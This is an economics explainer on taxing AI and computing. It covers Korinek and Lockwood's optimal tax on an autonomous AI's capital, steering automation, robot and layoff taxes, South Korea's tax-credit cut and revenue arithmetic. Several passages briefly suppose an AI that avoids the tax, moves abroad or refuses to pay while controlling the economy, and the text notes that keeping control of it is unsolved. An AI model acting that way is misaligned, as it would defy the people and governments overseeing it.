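A higher rate gives people a larger share now but makes the AI's capital grow more slowly. Starting from K(0), consumption in year t is

c(t) = τG × K(0) × [(1 − τ)G]^t

Korinek and Lockwood assume logarithmic utility, so a 1% increase in consumption adds the same amount to people's well-being whether they are rich or poor. They also assume that well-being next year counts for β times as much as well-being this year. Adding up all future years and leaving out the terms that don't depend on the tax gives

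ln τ/(1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)²

The first term is the benefit of taking a larger share every year. The second is the cost of slower growth, which is divided by (1 − β)² because it accumulates over time. At the best rate, a small increase adds as much to the first term as it subtracts from the second:

1/τ = β/[(1 − β)(1 − τ)]

Solving this gives τ* = 1 − β. If β is 0.96, the best tax rate is 4%. People who care more about the future would choose a lower rate, such as 2% if β is 0.98. The best rate doesn't depend on how productive the AI is or on its goals. A faster-growing AI increases the reward for waiting, but it also makes people richer later, so they need the extra money less. With logarithmic utility, these two effects cancel out.

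A 4% tax takes more than 4% of the AI's profit because it applies to almost everything the AI has. Suppose G is 1.2, so $100 of capital becomes $120 after a year. The government takes 4% of the $120, or $4.80. This is 24% of the AI's $20 gain, which is more than the 21% US corporate tax rate.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider people who are less willing to wait for higher consumption. Let σ be the percentage by which people are willing to let consumption grow faster when the reward for waiting rises by 1%. Logarithmic utility corresponds to σ = 1, but they consider values below one more realistic. People would then like their consumption to be multiplied by (βG)^σ each year. Since it actually grows as fast as the AI's capital, the best tax rate satisfies

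(1 − τ)G = (βG)^σ

τ* = 1 − β^σ × G^(σ − 1)

With β = 0.96, σ = 0.5 and G = 1.2, this gives 1 − 0.980 × 0.913, or 10.6%, which Korinek and Lockwood round to 11%. The government would take about $12.67 of the $120, or 63% of the AI's gain. The two rates lead to very different paths. For every $100 of capital the AI starts with, people would receive:

| Year | At 4% | At 10.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.80 | $12.67 |
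| 10 | $19.76 | $25.70 |
| 20 | $81 | $52 |
| 30 | $335 | $106 |

The lower rate raises more revenue from year 14 on. Whether that is worth the wait depends entirely on σ and β, which describe people's preferences rather than AI.

With σ = 0.5, however, the best rate also depends heavily on how fast the AI's capital grows. If it grew by only 5% a year before tax, the best rate would be 4.4%. If it doubled every year, the best rate would be 31%. Korinek takes very fast growth seriously in his other work, and the familiar 4% is a poor guide to the right tax rate in that case.

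### How much depends on the AI's behavior

The model assumes that people get nothing from the AI's own spending. Korinek and Lockwood say that if people valued this spending or the government could tax it, it would be better to raise revenue from it, as in Stage 1. Real AI systems might spend a lot on things people sell, such as land and electricity, which would give the sellers income to spend. The AI might also cure diseases because it needed the biology for something else. The model is most convincing for an economy where machines buy almost everything from other machines.

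Korinek and Lockwood think such an economy might also arise without an independent AI, if a few human owners already have everything they want and reinvest the rest. In the June interview, Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, whose wealth is mostly stock in Meta and who would rather let it grow than spend it. Trammell added that people who never get tired of accumulating capital will save the most and eventually own most of it. A consumption tax on these owners might bring in very little for decades. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, replied that if returns on capital fell, rich people would have less reason to invest and would spend more. The government could then go back to taxing consumption.

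The AI in the model also never tries to avoid the tax. Because its preferences are logarithmic, it spends the same share of its resources on its goals at any tax rate. A different AI might respond to a higher rate by moving more resources from taxable investment into untaxed spending. The tax base would shrink as the rate rose, so the government should probably choose a lower rate than the formula gives.

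Above all, the government has to be able to collect the money. In the model, one government can enforce the tax on an entity that owns the whole economy. In reality, the AI could move to a country with lower taxes, and Trammell and Patel suggest that the country that attracts the most capital might soon outgrow all the others combined. Suppose the tax can't reach half of the AI's capital, and each half reinvests what it has left. With G at 1.2, the untaxed half grows to 77% of the total after 30 years if the tax is 4%, and to 97% if it is 10.6%.

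An AI that controls the economy might also refuse to pay. Korinek and Lockwood mention that this wouldn't be a problem if a nonprofit or a government ran the AI for people's benefit. The AI would then spend nothing on its own goals, and with logarithmic utility it would give people a share 1 − β of its resources each year without any tax. The harvesting result gives a rule for how fast to spend in this case, but it doesn't show how people could keep control of the AI.

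The tax in the model falls on all of the AI's capital, but Korinek and Lockwood favor compute taxes in Stage 2 because compute might be the AI's main productive asset. An AI that also owned mines, power plants and robots could shift its investment toward them if the government taxed only its chips. In their January article, Korinek and Lockwood describe a broader tax on everything an AGI accumulates. They suggest building it from the corporate income tax, which would have to change considerably. Companies can now deduct depreciation and interest, which roughly exempts the normal return that a harvesting tax needs to cover.

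## Can slowing automation with a tax leave people better off?

Korinek and Lockwood evaluated compute taxes as a way to raise money. Korinek's other purpose, slowing disruptive growth, needs a different argument, because a tax that discourages something harmful can be worthwhile even if it raises very little. He had been working on that argument with Stiglitz for years, and in *Steering Technological Progress* (2026) they examine when a government should steer innovation in workers' favor and when it should rely on redistribution instead.

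They start with how a company picks its technology. A warehouse owner choosing between two ways of packing boxes compares their costs at today's wages. The owner ignores the effect on wages because one warehouse is too small to change them. But if thousands of warehouses install packing machines, packers everywhere earn less, including those whose employers installed none.

Unlike pollution, though, a fall in wages gives employers and customers what the packers lose. Korinek and Stiglitz pointed out in 2019 that if the government could redistribute money without waste, the winners could compensate the packers. The government would then have no reason to slow the technology. The case for steering it arises when the taxes needed for redistribution discourage work and saving, or when Congress won't pass them.

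### The planner's condition

Let A measure how far companies push a technology, Y the economy's output, and yᵢ the earnings of person i. Companies left alone push the technology until a little more of it adds nothing to output:

dY/dA = 0

A government that can't move any money also has to consider who earns it. If bᵢ is the value it places on an extra dollar for person i, it would stop where the winners' gains are worth exactly as much as the losers' losses:

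Σ bᵢ × dyᵢ/dA = 0

If every dollar counted equally, the two conditions would be the same, because everyone's earnings add up to output. They differ when the losers are poorer than the winners.

Real governments can move money, but some of it goes to waste. Suppose the last dollar of tax on person i wastes mᵢ dollars. An extra dollar for that person is then worth only 1 − mᵢ to the government, because that is what would reach someone else. The condition becomes

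dY/dA = Σ mᵢ × dyᵢ/dA

The government stops expanding use of the technology while more of it would still raise output, because sharing the gains would waste more than the extra output. It can make companies stop at the same point by taxing each unit of the technology by the amount that would be wasted in sharing the gains from one more unit. If transfers waste nothing, the best tax is zero.

Suppose a technology raises an engineer's pay from $100,000 to $102,000 and cuts a packer's from $40,000 to $39,000. Output rises by $1,000, so companies adopt it. If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, a dollar is worth 2.5 times as much to the packer, and the packer's $1,000 loss outweighs the engineer's $2,000 gain. A government that couldn't redistribute income from the engineer to the packer would block the technology.

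Now suppose the government can tax the engineer, but loses 30 cents of every dollar it transfers to the packer. It can take $1,429 from the engineer, replace the packer's $1,000 in lost pay, and still leave the engineer $571 ahead. The formula gives a tax of 30% of $2,000, or $600, which doesn't stop companies from adopting a technology that gains them $1,000. If 60 cents of every dollar were lost, replacing the packer's pay would take $2,500, more than the $2,000 the engineer gained. The tax would be $1,200, so companies would lose money by adopting the technology and wouldn't do it.

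Korinek gives different advice in his two lines of work largely because of this waste. Production efficiency, the principle behind his advice with Lockwood, holds when taxes on income and spending can share the gains well enough. His work with Stiglitz covers the case where they can't. The model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) is near the opposite extreme, because people work the same amount whatever the tax. Taxing the winners' wages therefore wastes nothing, and every group of workers can gain without any slowdown in AI.

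### A tax on robots

Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) consider a tax on robots that can do exactly what a worker does. No employer would pay a worker more than a robot costs, so the cost of a robot sets the wage. The tax raises the wage by the same amount, as long as companies still use some robots.

Suppose workers earn $30 an hour, and then robots appear that cost $15 an hour. Other capital, such as buildings, earns 40% of output. If the government gives the revenue to workers, the tax that makes them best off in this model is $10 per robot hour:

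| For each hour of human work | No robots | Untaxed robots | $10 tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | $30.00 | $15.00 | $25.00 |
| Hours of robot work | 0 | 4.66 | 0.58 |
| Workers' income, including tax revenue | $30.00 | $15.00 | $30.77 |
| Capital owners' income | $20.00 | $56.57 | $26.29 |
| Total income | $50.00 | $71.57 | $57.06 |

Compared with leaving robots untaxed, the tax doubles workers' income and reduces total income by 20%. Leaving robots untaxed and transferring $20 from capital owners to workers would be better for both groups than the tax, if none of the money were lost along the way. The robot tax becomes the better way to help workers only when nearly half of the money would be lost.

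In the model, a government that cares about both workers and owners will still tax robots if it values an extra dollar more in a worker's hands than in an owner's. But the model overstates the tax's benefits because it holds the amount of other capital fixed. In reality, owners whose income fell by half would invest less, which would lower wages.

Output falls less when the government slows automation only mildly. In an earlier version, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) let the government choose what share of tasks to automate. Suppose output is highest when 40% of tasks are automated, and the government gives capital owners 20% of the weight in its decisions and workers 80%. With logarithmic utility, it would automate about 30% of tasks. Output would be 2.3% lower than at 40%, workers' income 15% higher and owners' income 28% lower. The loss of output is small because machines have hardly any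 advantage in the tasks nearest the cutoff.

Steering can even raise output if companies automate to weaken workers' bargaining power. Specialized workers are hard to replace, which lets them bargain for higher pay. Korinek and Stiglitz show that a company may therefore choose a less productive process that makes its workers easier to replace. If the process produces $1,000 less but saves $3,000 in pay, the company gains $2,000 while the economy loses $1,000. A tax that discouraged the change would help workers without costing the country anything.

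### When labor is worth too little to protect

As technology makes labor less valuable, workers need more help, and taxing others heavily enough to pay for it becomes more wasteful. Each dollar of wages that steering preserves is therefore worth more, but there are fewer wages left to preserve.

Suppose steering can raise a worker's pay by 10%. At a salary of $60,000, the raise is $6,000, and if each extra dollar of pay saves the government 10 cents of waste, the benefit is $600. At $30,000, with 30 cents saved per dollar, the benefit rises to $900. At $5,000, even with 50 cents saved, it falls to $250. Korinek and Stiglitz find more generally that the benefits of steering rise as labor loses value, then fall beyond a threshold, after which the best policy shifts toward redistribution.

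Cheaper robots have a similar effect in the robot model. If they cost $3 an hour instead of $15, the best tax for workers would be $2 and their wage would be only $5. But companies would use so many robots that the tax would raise $174 for each hour of human work. Nearly all of the workers' income would then come from redistribution rather than wage protection.

This limits how much a compute tax could do for jobs in Korinek's AGI scenarios, where machines eventually do everything people can. Steering is suited to the period before that, and Korinek describes it in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* as a way to "buy time" to build institutions that don't depend on wages. If machines could eventually do nearly all work for less than it costs to keep a person alive, he thinks the best policy would be to phase out work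 gradually. He and Stiglitz also expect progress to focus increasingly on human well-being and less on making workers productive.

### Slower AI or different AI?

Korinek's article for the Institute proposes lower taxes on labor and perhaps "targeted taxes on purely labor-replacing technologies". Critics call a uniform compute tax blunt because it isn't targeted. Korinek says navigation systems help workers because they let people who don't know a city work there as drivers, while self-driving cars may eliminate those jobs.

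The amount of computing an AI system uses is also a poor guide to how many jobs it replaces. Suppose a company replaces a clerk who earns $40,000 a year with software that uses $500 of computing a year, while a laboratory spends $5 million on simulations that replace nobody. A 10% compute tax would add $50 a year to the cost of replacing the clerk and $500,000 to the cost of the research. The company would still replace the clerk, but the laboratory might well run fewer simulations.

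Korinek and Stiglitz's analysis can support either a tax or a subsidy on computing, depending on whether chips complement workers or replace them. In the 2021 version of their paper, they use advances in computer chips as an example of technology that makes capital more productive. If capital and labor are complements, which they consider more plausible, such advances raise wages relative to returns on capital, so a government that wanted to help workers would encourage better chips. If chips mostly replace people, as the robots in their other example do, that government would discourage them.

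A planner can also help poorer households by directing innovation toward the goods they buy, since their pay buys more when those goods get cheaper. If AI made legal advice or tutoring much cheaper, a tax that slowed AI could hurt the people it was meant to protect.

A government could try to tax only the harmful uses, but it would have to identify them. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* sorts technological change into five types and finds that only one, the creation of new tasks for people, is unambiguously good for workers. Even tools that make workers more productive can lower their pay. If AI lets each translator do twice as much but customers want only 50% more translation, there is work for fewer translators.

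Korinek's own classifications show how hard it is to tell which innovations help workers. His early memo, *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, lists ride-sharing platforms such as Uber among the innovations that raise demand for labor. By 2021, he and Stiglitz had written that these platforms seem to have lowered drivers' returns because they increased the effective supply of driving by more than the demand for it. Korinek acknowledges in the memo that an innovation's economic effects are hard to judge before it has been invented.

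EIG's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* makes this its first objection to steering. Its examples include the microwave oven, which began when an engineer noticed that his candy bar had melted next to a magnetron. With a uniform compute tax, the government doesn't have to guess what each invention will do, but only because it taxes good and bad inventions alike.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, are more sympathetic to AI taxes but reach a similar conclusion about uniform ones. They favor taxes aimed at specific harms, because a corrective tax should match the harm, and the same amount of an input can do very different amounts of harm in different places. They also warn that companies may treat a tax as permission to keep causing harm, which is a particular problem when money can't undo the damage.

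### When layoffs cost other companies customers

Korinek and Stiglitz's main argument for steering depends on caring how income is divided. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that companies would automate too much even if nobody cared how income is divided, because workers are also customers, and layoffs at one company reduce other companies' sales.

In their model, N identical companies sell to the same customers. A company that replaces a worker who earns w with AI that costs c saves w − c, although each further job is harder to automate than the last. The displaced worker recovers a share η of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and would have spent a share λ of the rest on these companies' products. Each layoff therefore costs the companies a combined

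ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

in sales. The company that lays off the worker bears only ℓ/N of this loss. The best tax charges it for the rest:

τ* = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with seven companies, AI that costs 30% of the wage, workers who recover 30% of their lost pay, and a λ of one half. At a wage of $50,000, each layoff saves the company $35,000 but reduces the seven companies' combined sales by $17,500, including $2,500 of its own. The best tax is $15,000 per layoff, which equals the sales lost by the other six companies.

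Without the tax, each company automates 65% of its jobs and earns $813 more per job than if nobody had automated. If all seven automated only 35%, each would earn $3,063 more, and workers would be better off too. But a company always gains by automating more than 35%, whatever the others do, so an agreement to stop there would fail unless someone enforced it. A single company with no competitors would choose to stop at 35%, because it would bear the whole loss in sales caused by its automation.

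A universal basic income doesn't fix this in the model, because people receive the same amount whether or not they lose their jobs, so each layoff still reduces sales by as much. A tax on profits doesn't fix it either, because a company that keeps 80% of its profit still chooses the level of automation that makes the profit highest. Retraining and wage insurance do help, by raising the income of people who have lost their jobs, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the tax revenue on these programs.

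The result depends heavily on where owners spend their money. In the basic model, they spend nothing on the companies' products, so each dollar that moves from workers to owners drops out of the industry's sales but stays in the economy. If owners buy houses or invest in power plants, builders gain customers as the seven companies lose them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem shrinks when owners spend more of their income in the industry. Their argument applies to the whole economy only if there is a general shortage of spending, which central banks usually try to prevent by cutting interest rates.

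They also define the right amount of automation unusually, as the amount that maximizes the companies' combined profits, so customers' gains from lower prices don't count. Under the model, the government should instead subsidize automation if displaced workers move to better-paid jobs, because each layoff then brings other companies more sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think such moves are unlikely, because in the past displaced workers have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

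Even if the model is right, a compute tax would be a weak way to apply it. The $15,000 tax is as large as the whole cost of the AI that replaces the worker. A compute tax would need a rate of 100% to have the same effect, or more if computing were only part of that cost. A 10% tax would add no more than $1,500 and reduce automation from 65% of jobs to 62%.

### Time to adjust

Simon Johnson called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever" in the Journal article. Someone can support a tax that slows automation without opposing automation in the long run, because rapid change causes harm of its own.

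Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, of whom 3,000 retire each year, and AI will eliminate 30,000 of the jobs. If this takes ten years, employers can avoid layoffs by not replacing the people who retire. If it takes four years, only 12,000 will have retired, and 18,000 people will be laid off.

But slowing the change also delays its benefits. If AI saves $10,000 a year for each job it eliminates, and the cuts come at a steady pace, stretching them from four years to ten costs $900 million in lost savings, or $50,000 for each layoff avoided. That would be worth paying if a layoff cost a worker more than $50,000 over the rest of their career and the government had no cheaper way to help. In an occupation where AI saved $40,000 a year per job, each layoff avoided would cost $200,000.

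Borrowing limits strengthen the case for slowing automation. Beraja and Zorzi, whose work Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas discuss, find that companies automate inefficiently when displaced workers can't borrow while they look for new work. A laid-off accountant with no savings may have to take the first job available, even if six months of training would lead to a much better one. The government could also help by lending the accountant money, without taxing computing.

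### How high should the tax be?

In Korinek and Stiglitz's simplest case, the government can't redistribute at all. It has more tools in the robot-tax models of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles and, later, Costinot and Werning. In Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's model, the government can set any income tax rates but can't see what kind of work people do. If it offers generous support to everyone with low pay, skilled people can work less and claim the support too. A tax on robots raises routine workers' pay directly, so the government doesn't have to redistribute as much through the income tax.

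The tax is temporary in this model. People already in routine jobs may be unable to change careers, but young people can choose their occupations knowing what robots can do. The best rate therefore starts above zero and, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note, falls to zero as the displaced generations retire.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning derive formulas for the best tax on a technology using evidence about how it changes wages at different income levels, rather than a detailed model of the economy. For the United States, they estimate that the best tax on robots is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. They also find that technological progress is always welcome, even when the government's tax tools are limited, so a government can want better robots and still place a small tax on them.

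The two calculations concern robots, which mostly replace factory workers. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) treat AI separately from physical capital and distinguish cognitive work from manual work. They find that the government should start taxing AI when cognitive workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs, which may happen once AI can replace people across enough cognitive tasks. The extreme scenario for 2030, in which office pay falls while electricians' pay rises by a third, looks like an economy where this could happen, but the modest scenario does not.

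*Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) compares four taxes in a model of the US economy where automation replaces less-skilled workers. The government changes one tax at a time and gives any extra revenue to those workers. The best robot tax is zero, the best tax on capital income is small, and a consumption tax raises welfare the most. The robot tax does badly because it leads companies to acquire fewer of the machines that make the economy more productive.

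That comparison covers only the long run, after the economy has fully adjusted. It leaves out the years when displaced workers are looking for new jobs, which is when Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles would tax robots. The two findings are therefore compatible. Together they support a low tax that ends on a schedule but give little support to a permanent one.

None of these rates applies directly to compute, because a robot on an assembly line usually does something a person used to do, while much of the world's computing never replaced anyone. A tax that covers a broader mix of uses helps displaced workers less per dollar of tax.

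### What slower adoption costs

ITIF objects mainly to the lost productivity, and even small reductions in growth add up. If a tax reduced annual growth from 2% to 1.8%, the economy would be nearly 4% smaller after 20 years than without the tax, and the workers the tax was meant to help would bear part of that loss.

Korinek gives this drawback a lot of weight. In the Complexity Science Hub's *Leading expert Anton Korinek weighs in*, he says that one of the biggest mistakes would be not to use AI for tasks it clearly does better than people. He wants society to fully compensate those who lose out and share the benefits broadly. This position is closer to his advice with Lockwood than to a tax that slows AI.

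Albrecht argues that the reasoning behind a corrective tax can justify a subsidy instead, because a company that adopts AI may benefit people who don't pay for it more than it harms others. Suppose a repair firm spends months learning to schedule its work with AI, and competitors save $5,000 by copying the method, while displaced dispatchers lose $3,000 without compensation. The benefit to others exceeds the harm by $2,000. Taxing the firm for the $3,000 alone would further discourage this kind of experimentation, when more of it would benefit the economy.

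His argument is strongest for research and early experiments, where other people learn the most. It is weaker for the thousandth company to install the same customer service software, because nobody else learns anything new and the layoffs hurt as much as they did at the first company. The benefits to others also don't automatically outweigh a distributional loss, since the people who save money may be much richer than the people who lose their jobs. But someone who wants a corrective tax has to count the benefits as well as the harms, and the models that recommend taxing automation mostly leave out this kind of learning.

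### South Korea's smaller tax credit

The closest thing to a real test of an automation tax comes from South Korea, where Moon Jae-in's government announced in 2017 that it would reduce a tax credit for companies that invested in automation. The change took effect in 2018. Yoon's *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* reported at the time that it might slow automation. Like a tax, the reduction made robots more expensive for companies, although the government still subsidized the purchases.

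In *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, Holtmann, Braun and colleagues compared robot installations across industries and followed individual companies. Investment in automation fell sharply in industries with many companies affected by the tax. Companies with enough money shifted from robots toward workers, while those short of money cut investment overall.

Accounts of the effect on jobs differ. According to the abstract by Holtmann and colleagues, affected companies increased employment. ITIF (2026), summarizing the same reform, writes that the average effect on employment was statistically insignificant and that only companies without financial constraints hired more. In both accounts, those companies replaced some robots with people, but it is much less certain whether this increased total employment across all affected companies.

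ITIF also reports that Korean industries installed 28% fewer robots than their Japanese counterparts after the change, a surprisingly large difference for such a small change in price. It puts the cut in the credit for large companies at 7% of the investment to 3%. According to The Korea Times' *Don't tax the robot* (2025), the credit fell from 3% to 1% for large companies and from 5% to 3% for mid-sized ones, and stayed at 7% for small ones. The Korea Times figures fit better with Yoon's report, which gives a range of 3% to 7% before the cut.

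By The Korea Times' figures, the change raised a large company's cost for a $1 million robot system, after the credit, from $970,000 to $990,000, or about 2%. ITIF's figures imply an increase of about 4%. If an increase of either size really reduced installations by 28%, robot purchases are extremely sensitive to price, and even a small tax would slow automation a lot.

But some of the drop may have other causes. Companies knew about the cut in advance and could have bought robots early to get the larger credit, which would have reduced purchases in the following years. Korean and Japanese industries may also have followed different trends for reasons unrelated to taxes. Japan had used its own tax credit, and *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) finds that eligible companies adopted more robots. This supports the view that companies respond to the price of automation, but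 Japan is a less suitable comparison if its credits changed in the same years.

Robots may be a poor guide to AI as well. Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption* describes a study published by the Bank of Korea's research institute. Korean companies that adopted robots employed about 2% fewer people than companies that did not, while companies that adopted AI employed more. Growing companies may be more likely to try AI, so this doesn't prove that AI creates jobs. If AI does create jobs, a compute tax modeled on South Korea's experience with robots would discourage hiring.

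No study has measured the effect of a tax on computing power, and researchers would need to know more than how it changed hiring at the affected companies. They would need to know how much income displaced workers recover and how quickly, since the harm in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model disappears if workers recover all of it. They would also need to know how much money the government wastes when it helps people directly, because that determines whether it is better to tax the technology or compensate the packer. Finally, they would need to know what companies stop using AI for when computing becomes more expensive. If companies mainly gave up research and tools that help their workers, the tax would slow the economy without protecting many jobs.

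If a single state taxed computing, researchers could compare it with neighboring states. But companies could rent computing elsewhere, so even a large drop in the state's computing might not mean they had automated less.

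## Can one tax both raise money and slow automation?

For any single job, a compute tax either raises money or slows automation, because a company pays the tax only if it keeps using AI for that job. Reviewing the contract costs $95 with an AI system and $100 with a lawyer. If the whole $95 pays for computing, a 10% tax raises the AI system's price to $104.50, so the company goes back to the lawyer and the government collects nothing. When $500 of computing a year replaces the clerk paid $40,000, the same tax collects $50 a year and the clerk is still out of work.

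Across a whole economy, the tax can both raise money and slow automation, as Korinek intends, because it stops companies from automating some jobs and collects revenue when they automate others. It first stops the automation that saves the least, which is in one respect the right order. Using AI for the contract saves only $5 and takes $100 from the lawyer, so the economy gives up little when the lawyer gets the work back. Replacing the clerk saves the company $39,500, and the tax barely reduces that saving. But the tax also stops uses of computing that were only just worth their cost and never replaced anyone.

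### What the government can choose

Let t be the tax rate and η the elasticity of AI use with respect to its price. If users pay the whole tax on top of the old price, use falls to

(1 + t)^−η

of its old level. The government then collects

t(1 + t)^−η

as a share of what users spent before the tax. The elasticities in this table are illustrations, not estimates:

| Tax rate | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
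|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Use −5%, revenue 9.5% | Use −9%, revenue 9.1% | Use −17%, revenue 8.3% |
| 50% | Use −18%, revenue 41% | Use −33%, revenue 33% | Use −56%, revenue 22% |
| 100% | Use −29%, revenue 71% | Use −50%, revenue 50% | Use −75%, revenue 25% |
| 200% | Use −42%, revenue 115% | Use −67%, revenue 67% | Use −89%, revenue 22% |

The conflict that Gordon and Patel see between the two goals holds along each row, where a stronger response means a bigger slowdown and less revenue. But the government controls only the tax rate, and down each column a higher rate both slows AI more and raises more money until revenue peaks. Slowing AI further reduces revenue only beyond that peak. The peak is at a tax rate of 1/(η − 1), where η is the elasticity, so with an elasticity of 2 it is at 100%. If the elasticity is 1 or less, there is no peak.

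At a tax rate of 10%, revenue hardly depends on the elasticity, but automation slows more than three times as much when the elasticity is 2 as when it is 0.5. A government that sets a low rate can therefore predict its revenue fairly well but has little idea how much automation the tax will prevent.

Doing both is harder when the government has a target for each purpose. To cut AI use by 30%, it would need a tax of 104% if the elasticity is 0.5, which would raise revenue equal to 73% of the old base. If the elasticity is 2, a tax just under 20% would be enough, but it would raise only 14%. A single rate that meets one target would meet the other only by luck. Economists associate this problem with Jan Tinbergen, who argued that a government needs at least as many policy tools as it has goals.

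### How strongly would users respond?

*Position*, a paper on token taxes for the machine learning conference ICML, calls for economic modeling of how much of the tax companies would pass on to customers and how much waste it would cause. Both depend on the elasticity.

The South Korean robot figures are a poor substitute because the smaller tax credit probably caused only part of the 28% drop in installations. If the resulting 2% to 4% rise in price had caused all of it, the elasticity would have to be between 8 and 16, and a tax would raise the most revenue at a rate of 14% or less.

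The elasticity also differs from buyer to buyer. The company that replaced its clerk would pay several times as much for the software before it rehired anyone, so its elasticity is close to zero. An AI developer with a fixed budget for training has an elasticity of exactly 1. If it has $10 billion to spend and the tax is 10%, it buys $9.09 billion of computing and pays $909 million in tax. Someone who generates pictures for fun may stop if the price rises slightly. The average elasticity across these buyers could predict total revenue reasonably well and still be useless for predicting how many jobs the tax would save.

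Gordon and Patel add that the base of a tax on training shrinks as training becomes more efficient. A developer that learns to train the same model with half the compute pays half the tax, but the model still replaces as many people.

### A slowdown of weeks or years

AI use is growing quickly, so a tax would probably delay growth rather than reduce use below today's level. If use would otherwise double every year, a cut of 29% puts it six months behind and a cut of 75% puts it two years behind. A 10% tax would delay growth by 25 days with an elasticity of 0.5, and by a little over three months with an elasticity of 2.

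Few workers could retrain in 25 days. The occupation with 100,000 workers needed six more years to avoid layoffs, and no tax rate in the table delays automation by nearly that long unless users respond very strongly. The calculation leaves out the feedback loops in Korinek's growth models. If the tax also reduced the computing used for AI research, the delay could grow over time.

Falling prices would also offset the tax. One objection to Mark Cuban's plan, summarized in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, is that token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years. At that pace, about seven weeks of falling prices would make up for a tax that doubled the price. The 200-fold figure presumably describes the price of a fixed level of ability, so customers who keep moving to newer models would see their bills fall much less.

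A tax set in cents has the reverse problem. Cuban's maximum of 50 cents per million tokens is 5% of a $10 price. If the price fell 200-fold to five cents, the same tax would be ten times the price. Congress could lower the tax as the price fell, but then revenue would collapse unless people used far more tokens.

Cigarette taxes, one of the comparisons in Moneywise, have both raised money and discouraged smoking for decades. In 2009 the federal tax rose from 39 cents to $1.01 a pack, and yearly receipts from tobacco taxes more than doubled, to about $17 billion. Smoking continued to decline, and the receipts later declined with it. But a tax on AI would lose its effect much sooner than the same percentage tax on cigarettes, because AI becomes cheaper and more capable every year.

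### Who pays

The assumption so far has been that users pay the whole tax. If companies that sell chips or AI services pay some of it out of their economic rents, prices rise less and automation slows less.

Suppose AI chips sell for $30,000 each. Nobody would pay more than $50,000, and sales fall in a straight line as the price rises toward that limit. The government then charges buyers $3,000 a chip. What happens next depends on the sellers:

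| Chip market | Buyer pays, with tax | Seller keeps | Chips sold | Revenue per 100 chips sold before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories already sell all they can make | $30,000 | $27,000 | No change | $300,000 |
| One seller, which can make more for $10,000 each | $31,500 | $28,500 | −7.5% | $277,500 |
| Many competing sellers, with costs of $30,000 each | $33,000 | $30,000 | −15% | $255,000 |

When factories can't make more chips, buyers will take the whole supply only if each chip costs them no more than $30,000, including tax. The seller therefore has to absorb the $3,000 tax. The government raises the most money in this case but doesn't slow automation. When many sellers compete, none has excess profit to absorb the tax, so buyers pay all of it and buy fewer chips.

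The single seller makes $20,000 on every chip and could easily absorb the tax, but it passes half of the tax on to buyers. The tax reduces the profit on each chip, so the seller loses less than before when a higher price drives away a few sales. Large profits in the chip industry therefore don't guarantee that a compute tax would come out of those profits. A tax on profits would, because the price that earns the most before the tax also earns the most after it.

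This is why Korinek and Lockwood treat the rents of compute producers separately. A tax on those rents raises money without slowing automation. Gordon and Patel agree that taxing a true windfall doesn't reduce the investment behind it, but they think such windfalls are hard to capture and that substantial revenue may be years away.

A chip shortage also affects when the tax would slow automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, slowing automation would help wages most while chips are scarce, but a tax on scarce chips mainly takes money from their makers or owners. The tax would start to reduce the number of chips only once factories caught up with demand, when slowing automation could hold wages back. It might slow automation earlier if it discouraged chip makers from building new factories.

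Michel argues that workers also bear taxes on capital, because lower investment reduces their wages, and cites a review in which 1% more capital per worker raises wages by about 3%. That estimate seems far too large. In the kind of economy Korinek and Lockwood assume, where 40% of income goes to capital, 1% more capital raises wages by 0.4%. Michel may be right that these taxes lower wages as long as machines still make workers more productive, but the smaller effect would be much easier to offset with the revenue.

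Wossnig finds in his model that taxes on compute and tokens largely miss the most valuable part of AI, which is the rent that AI companies earn on their intellectual property, as distinct from the ordinary return on machines. In the main version of the model, that rent is about an eighth of output, and it could double to a quarter as AI does more whole jobs. The finding mostly concerns countries like Britain that pay foreign companies for AI. For a country that owns the companies, as the United States does, he recommends progressive taxes and wealth taxes.

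### How much money is there?

Chips, cloud computing and AI services overlap as tax bases, so a government can't simply add them together. Part of a subscriber's $20 pays for the computing that the AI developer rents, and part of that rent pays for the chips. A 10% tax on all three would therefore tax some of the same dollars three times.

Michel cites the broadest single figure in the debate, an optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending in 2027, or about 4% of the size of the US economy. This is a generous estimate of the base for a US tax, which would miss any spending in other countries. A tax on computing hardware alone would also leave out buildings and power equipment.

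A 10% tax on $1.4 trillion would bring in $140 billion if nobody changed their behavior. With the elasticities from the earlier table, it would bring in between $116 billion and $133 billion. Federal tax revenue is about $5.3 trillion, going by what the individual income tax raised in 2025 and its share of the total. The United States has about 270 million adults, which gives the cost of a basic income:

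| Tax or program | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Cuban's token tax, by his own estimate | 10 |
| 10% tax on $1.4 trillion, η = 2 | 116 |
| 10% tax on $1.4 trillion, η = 0.5 | 133 |
| Basic income of $100 a month for every adult | 324 |
| Basic income of $500 a month for every adult | 1,620 |
| All federal tax revenue | 5,300 |

The tax would add a little over 2% to federal revenue, enough to give every adult about $40 a month. Paying each adult $500 a month from the same base would take a 200% tax if the elasticity is 0.5. If the elasticity is 1 or more, no rate would raise enough. Albrecht is therefore right to warn of "astronomical rates" for a basic income of that size.

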